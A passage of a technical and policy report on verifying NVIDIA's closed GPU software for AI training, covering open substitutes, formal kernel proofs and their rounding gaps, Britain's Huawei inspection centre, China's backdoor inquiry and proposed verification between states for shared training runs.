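By late 2026, several of NVIDIA's closed software components had open substitutes, but these did not form a complete, well-tested path from a training script to the chip.

| Closed part | Substitute | What remains closed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS | DeepSeek's DeepGEMM; Yang and colleagues' Triton kernels | The step from PTX to machine code |
| NVCC | Clang, which can compile CUDA C++ to PTX | The same step |
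| The last part of ptxas, which encodes instructions | F2Asm | Translation of PTX into instructions |
| CUDA runtime | LibreCUDA | A compiler, and the chip's firmware |

*LibreCUDA* sends finished machine code to an NVIDIA chip without using the company's closed runtime. This would let a laboratory avoid the driver's PTX compiler, but somebody would still have to produce the machine code.

The largest missing piece is an open translator from PTX to machine code for current data-centre chips. It would have to choose the instructions, assign registers and put the instructions in a safe and fast order. This is feasible in principle, as researchers showed in 2022 when they built an open compiler that went from LLVM straight to NVIDIA machine code in about 14,000 lines of code. But the machine code changes between chip generations, and NVIDIA does not fully document it.

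DeepSeek's matrix library shows that open kernels need not be slow. Besides copying cuBLAS, Yang and colleagues changed Triton's compiler to always add numbers in a fixed, balanced order. Of the 27 kernels they tested, 19 ran within 10% of the speed of the unrestricted version, and five were faster. By contrast, Intel warns that making its math library for ordinary processors use a fixed code path can more than halve the library's speed.

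An open assembler might make kernels run faster. *CuAsmRL* (2025) describes earlier open assemblers for NVIDIA chips and uses one to reorder the instructions in finished kernels. According to Gai, this sped up a set of language-model kernels by 9% on average and by up to 26%, so NVIDIA's ptxas does not always find the best order.

Another option is to use other chips, such as AMD's, which don't need NVIDIA's closed assembler. NHR PerfLab's *SCALE Technical Presentation* (2026) describes SCALE, a system for running CUDA programs on chips from other companies. Its developers modified LLVM to replace NVCC, and either rewrite closed libraries such as cuBLAS or use AMD's equivalents. An auditor could use SCALE to run the same CUDA source without NVIDIA's software, but the results would differ in rounding.

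### Proving a compiler correct

CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that compiling a program doesn't change its meaning. According to Yang and colleagues' review of earlier work, the proof covers floating-point arithmetic under the IEEE 754 standard, so the compiler can't change the last digits of a sum by rearranging it. Such proofs take great effort, and CompCert's covers compilation only as far as assembly language for ordinary processors, not GPUs.

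Translation validation checks each compilation instead of the compiler. A separate tool turns the program before and after a compiler transformation into logical formulas, then uses an automatic solver to check whether the new version could do anything the old one did not allow. Alive2 does this for LLVM's intermediate language, which Triton and XLA both use. A related tool, Alive-FP, checks LLVM's rules for simplifying floating-point expressions. MLIR-TV works on MLIR, the family of intermediate languages on which Triton and much of XLA rely. It uses a looser description of floating-point arithmetic that allows more results than the real operations do, so that the solver can finish in reasonable time.

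This approach suits the tampering problem well because a validator that an attacker hasn't altered can detect a wrong translation whatever caused it, and the validator is usually much smaller than the compiler. Applying the approach fully to ptxas requires an exact description of what NVIDIA's machine code does.

### Proofs about GPU kernels

Since 2025, several groups have proved individual GPU kernels correct. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a tool that runs a kernel's PTX with symbols in place of numbers to get a formula for each output. Volta does the same for a simpler reference kernel and checks that the formulas are equal.

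For softmax, a simple kernel computes

exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

while flash attention first subtracts the highest score M from every score:

exp(xᵢ − M) / (exp(x₁ − M) + … + exp(xₙ − M))

The two expressions are equal because exp(−M) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Volta proved such equalities in less than three minutes for every kernel tested, including convolution, matrix multiplication and attention. The tool needs fixed matrix sizes and rejects kernels whose branches depend on the data.

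*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of proof to newer kernels, in which some threads load data while others start multiplications. Of 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers, it proved 105 correct and flagged possible errors in 64. A successful proof typically took 15 seconds. The findings led to fixes in several widely used projects, including NVIDIA's CUTLASS. SentryWard also identified unnecessary waiting points, and removing them made some kernels up to 15% faster.

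AI now writes many of the longer proofs. This is fairly safe in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, because a small program checks every step and normally rejects a proof that contains a mistake. People still have to check the claim being proved and the description of the GPU it depends on.

*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) proves several kernels correct with help from AI, including a matrix multiplication for the H100's tensor cores and a simple version of flash attention. The proofs took 34,034 lines for 454 PTX instructions, or about 75 lines per instruction. Half of those lines are for one matrix kernel with 98 instructions. The definitions that describe the GPU take only 2,629 lines. The kernels were written by hand to keep them simple, and the code that real compilers generate would be harder to prove correct.

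The LARK system proved nine of ten production kernels correct and found a data race in the other. Zhang and colleagues also combined LARK with AI agents that write kernels. The combined system wrote and proved correct 10 of 12 simple kernels with the model GLM 5.3, and all five harder ones with Opus 5.5.

A proof covers every permitted input, so it can rule out a trigger too rare for random testing to find, but it establishes only what the theorem states. LARK's theorem covers only the memory where the kernel's output belongs, so a kernel could return the right product, overwrite another matrix, and still pass. Koska and colleagues' description of the GPU includes every allocated byte of its main memory, so it could support a theorem that rules out such an overwrite.

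### What the proofs leave out

All four systems treat floating-point numbers as real numbers with unlimited digits. A kernel that lost small numbers by adding them to large ones in BF16 could therefore pass their checks. So could the flash attention kernel that ruined GPT-2 runs, because its formula was correct and only its rounding was biased. Koska and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether rounding could make training diverge.

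A proof that ignores rounding can also miss a branch. A comparison that is always true for real numbers may be false after rounding, and the chip would then run code that the proof treats as unreachable. Volta and SentryWard avoid this by rejecting branches that depend on the data, but Koska and colleagues' system allows such branches.

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) asked AI models to write 30 kernels and prove, taking FP32 rounding into account, that each gave the same results as its PyTorch specification. Claude Opus 5 succeeded with all 30, and a separate tool confirmed that 22 of them were also free of data races and memory errors. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded with 18, of which 11 passed the same check.

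The method caught a kernel that returned negative zero where PyTorch returned positive zero, a difference that doesn't exist for real numbers. It also rejected five attempts at a softmax kernel that ignored invalid numbers instead of passing them on.

These proofs start from CUDA source, which a separate program translates into a sequential version, so they leave NVCC and everything below it unchecked. They also treat the exponential as an unknown function shared by the kernel and the specification, so a proof would still hold if someone altered the exponential routine. The kernel has to add numbers in the order that the specification gives, so a correct kernel that adds them in a faster order would fail.

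| System | What it checks | Treatment of floating point | Lowest level covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | The whole compiler | IEEE 754 rounding | Assembly language for ordinary processors |
| Alive2 | Each compilation | Rounding included | LLVM's intermediate language |
| MLIR-TV | Each compilation | Looser than real rounding | MLIR |
| Volta | One kernel | Real numbers | PTX |
| SentryWard | One kernel | Real numbers | PTX |
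| Koska and colleagues' system | One kernel or a series | Real numbers | PTX |
| LARK | One kernel | Real numbers; rounding only tested | PTX, CUDA or AMD's HIP |
| Browne and colleagues' system | One kernel | FP32 rounding, exponentials undefined | CUDA source |

None of these covers GPU machine code. A proof that covered it and included rounding would also need an exact description of the tensor cores. Valpey and colleagues wrote one for three older generations of NVIDIA chips (Volta, Turing and Ampere) in a form that automatic solvers can use. They used it to show that a multiplication method designed to be more accurate than an earlier one is less accurate for some inputs.

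They also give an example of why a proof about PTX can't establish the exact bits of the final result. One PTX instruction for multiplying matrices ran on the tensor cores of older chips. For Ampere chips, NVIDIA's software turns the same instruction into a series of ordinary multiply-adds, which round quite differently.

Koska and colleagues suggest proving the machine code itself correct, which would remove the need to trust ptxas. The main obstacle is NVIDIA's incomplete documentation. Tools such as F2Asm can help identify each instruction, but researchers would still have to establish what each one does.

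### Britain's Huawei inspection centre

The most direct approach is to have inspectors read the source code, and Britain has tried this with a foreign company, Huawei. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010 to examine the company's telecommunications equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed high-level British security clearance, and a board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre oversaw it.

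The inspectors had the source code but could not show that Huawei had used it to build the software in British networks. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes an attempt to rebuild four products and match them to the released versions. The rebuilt files had to be equivalent to the released ones but not identical, so the inspectors could accept differences they understood. After years of work, Huawei had produced one product with a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with other equipment.

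The board blamed Huawei's build process. The machines that compiled the software contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of the compilers were obsolete, and some gave different output each time. Components that appeared to have the same version number differed significantly. British officials had first asked Huawei in 2010 to bring this under control. By 2019, the inspectors thought redesigning the whole process would be better than continuing to try to match files. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

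The situation improved in 2020, when Huawei supplied eight product builds that the inspectors could easily link to the source code, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Huawei also promised to do the same for every official release of its carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020.

By then, the government had decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. New American trade restrictions had made officials doubt that they could still get enough assurance about some products. The restrictions also disrupted the centre, which had to move to a separate company to keep operating.

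The Huawei case shows that source code is much less useful to inspectors who can't repeat the build process. Other companies' builds may be easier to repeat, because the board considered Huawei's process unusually poor and described repeatable builds as normal in well-managed software engineering. But the inspectors also had advantages that a foreign government might not have with NVIDIA, such as about 40 staff and a supplier that wanted to keep its customers. Even a successful match would have shown only that the product corresponded to the source code, which could still contain flaws. The inspectors separately reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 alone.

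### China's questions to NVIDIA

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and claims that American experts considered tracking and remote shutdown technology for NVIDIA's chips to be mature. Its announcement included no technical findings.

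NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber, said they also had no "kill switches" or spyware, and argued that such features would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit. Chinese authorities nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20. In September they reportedly told major technology firms to stop buying another NVIDIA chip made for China.

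In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional software that would let data-centre operators monitor their chips, including the chips' locations. The company planned to publish the source code for the part that customers install so that they could inspect it.

The dispute was about remote control and tracking, not altered arithmetic, but it shows how hard it is to resolve a suspicion of hidden functions. NVIDIA can't disprove one with a public statement, and its customers can't rule one out without access to the closed software and the chip design. Reproducible builds of the driver and libraries would have answered part of the question, but they would not have settled anything about the hardware.

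### Proposals for verification between states

Cankaya cites several proposals for how rival states could check that each is keeping to an agreement on AI, including ones from the research organisation RAND, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Baker and colleagues at RAND (2025) describe six largely independent methods. One uses security features inside the chips, two attach separate monitoring devices, and the other three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Having several methods helps because a backdoor in one closed component would not defeat all of them. But much of the technology still has to be built and tested.

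Harack and colleagues at Oxford (2025) are fairly optimistic that states could verify many important agreements without speculative new technology. Scher and Thiergart at MIRI (2024) argue that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. Both papers mainly address whether a state is training or running models it has promised not to. A state could pass such a check while its own training software was corrupted.

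Cankaya's work addresses the software more directly by letting one state recompute a sample of the other's declared computation bit for bit. If the results did not have to match exactly, Cankaya warns, a dishonest state could modify its training software to hide extra computation and blame the differences on rounding. But this check would not detect an altered library that both states used.

### Partners in a shared training run

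Two states that trained a model together would have to trust the software as well as each other. If one of them was the United States and the chips came from NVIDIA, the US government would have legal power over the supplier of the closed software, and the other state would reasonably want more than a promise that nobody had tampered with it. The two states would need to settle at least three things before training began.

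**Frozen versions.** The partners would list the hash of every library, compiler, driver and firmware file. They would also have to freeze the machine code, because the driver and cuDNN can generate more of it on the cluster. They could compile all the kernels beforehand, save the machine code and any autotuner's choices, and block everything else. Each partner could obtain NVIDIA's files through a different channel and compare hashes, which would expose a version made for only one of them.

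**Control of updates.** A run that lasts months may need an urgent security fix, so freezing the software completely is risky. The cluster could accept a new file only if both partners had signed it with their own keys. Before signing, each would repeat some saved training steps with the old and new versions and compare the results. A fix to the network software should leave every bit of the results unchanged. If an update to a matrix library changed any bits, the partners would need an explanation before they continued. They would also need a rule for cases where one refuses to sign, since otherwise either could stop the run.

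**A reference computation for each partner.** Each partner could write its own reference program from a shared written specification of the arithmetic, since a program written by one side would not reassure the other. Each would write its program for ordinary processors and compile it with tools it trusted. After every training step, the cluster would publish hashes of its results. The partners would then jointly draw random numbers to choose which calculations to recompute, so that neither could predict the choice.

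If the two reference programs agreed with each other but not with the cluster, the partners would have good reason to suspect the cluster's software or a faulty chip. If the two programs disagreed, at least one would be wrong or the specification would be unclear, and the partners could work through that single calculation by hand. They would also have to agree on a matrix library at the start, because the specification depends on it.
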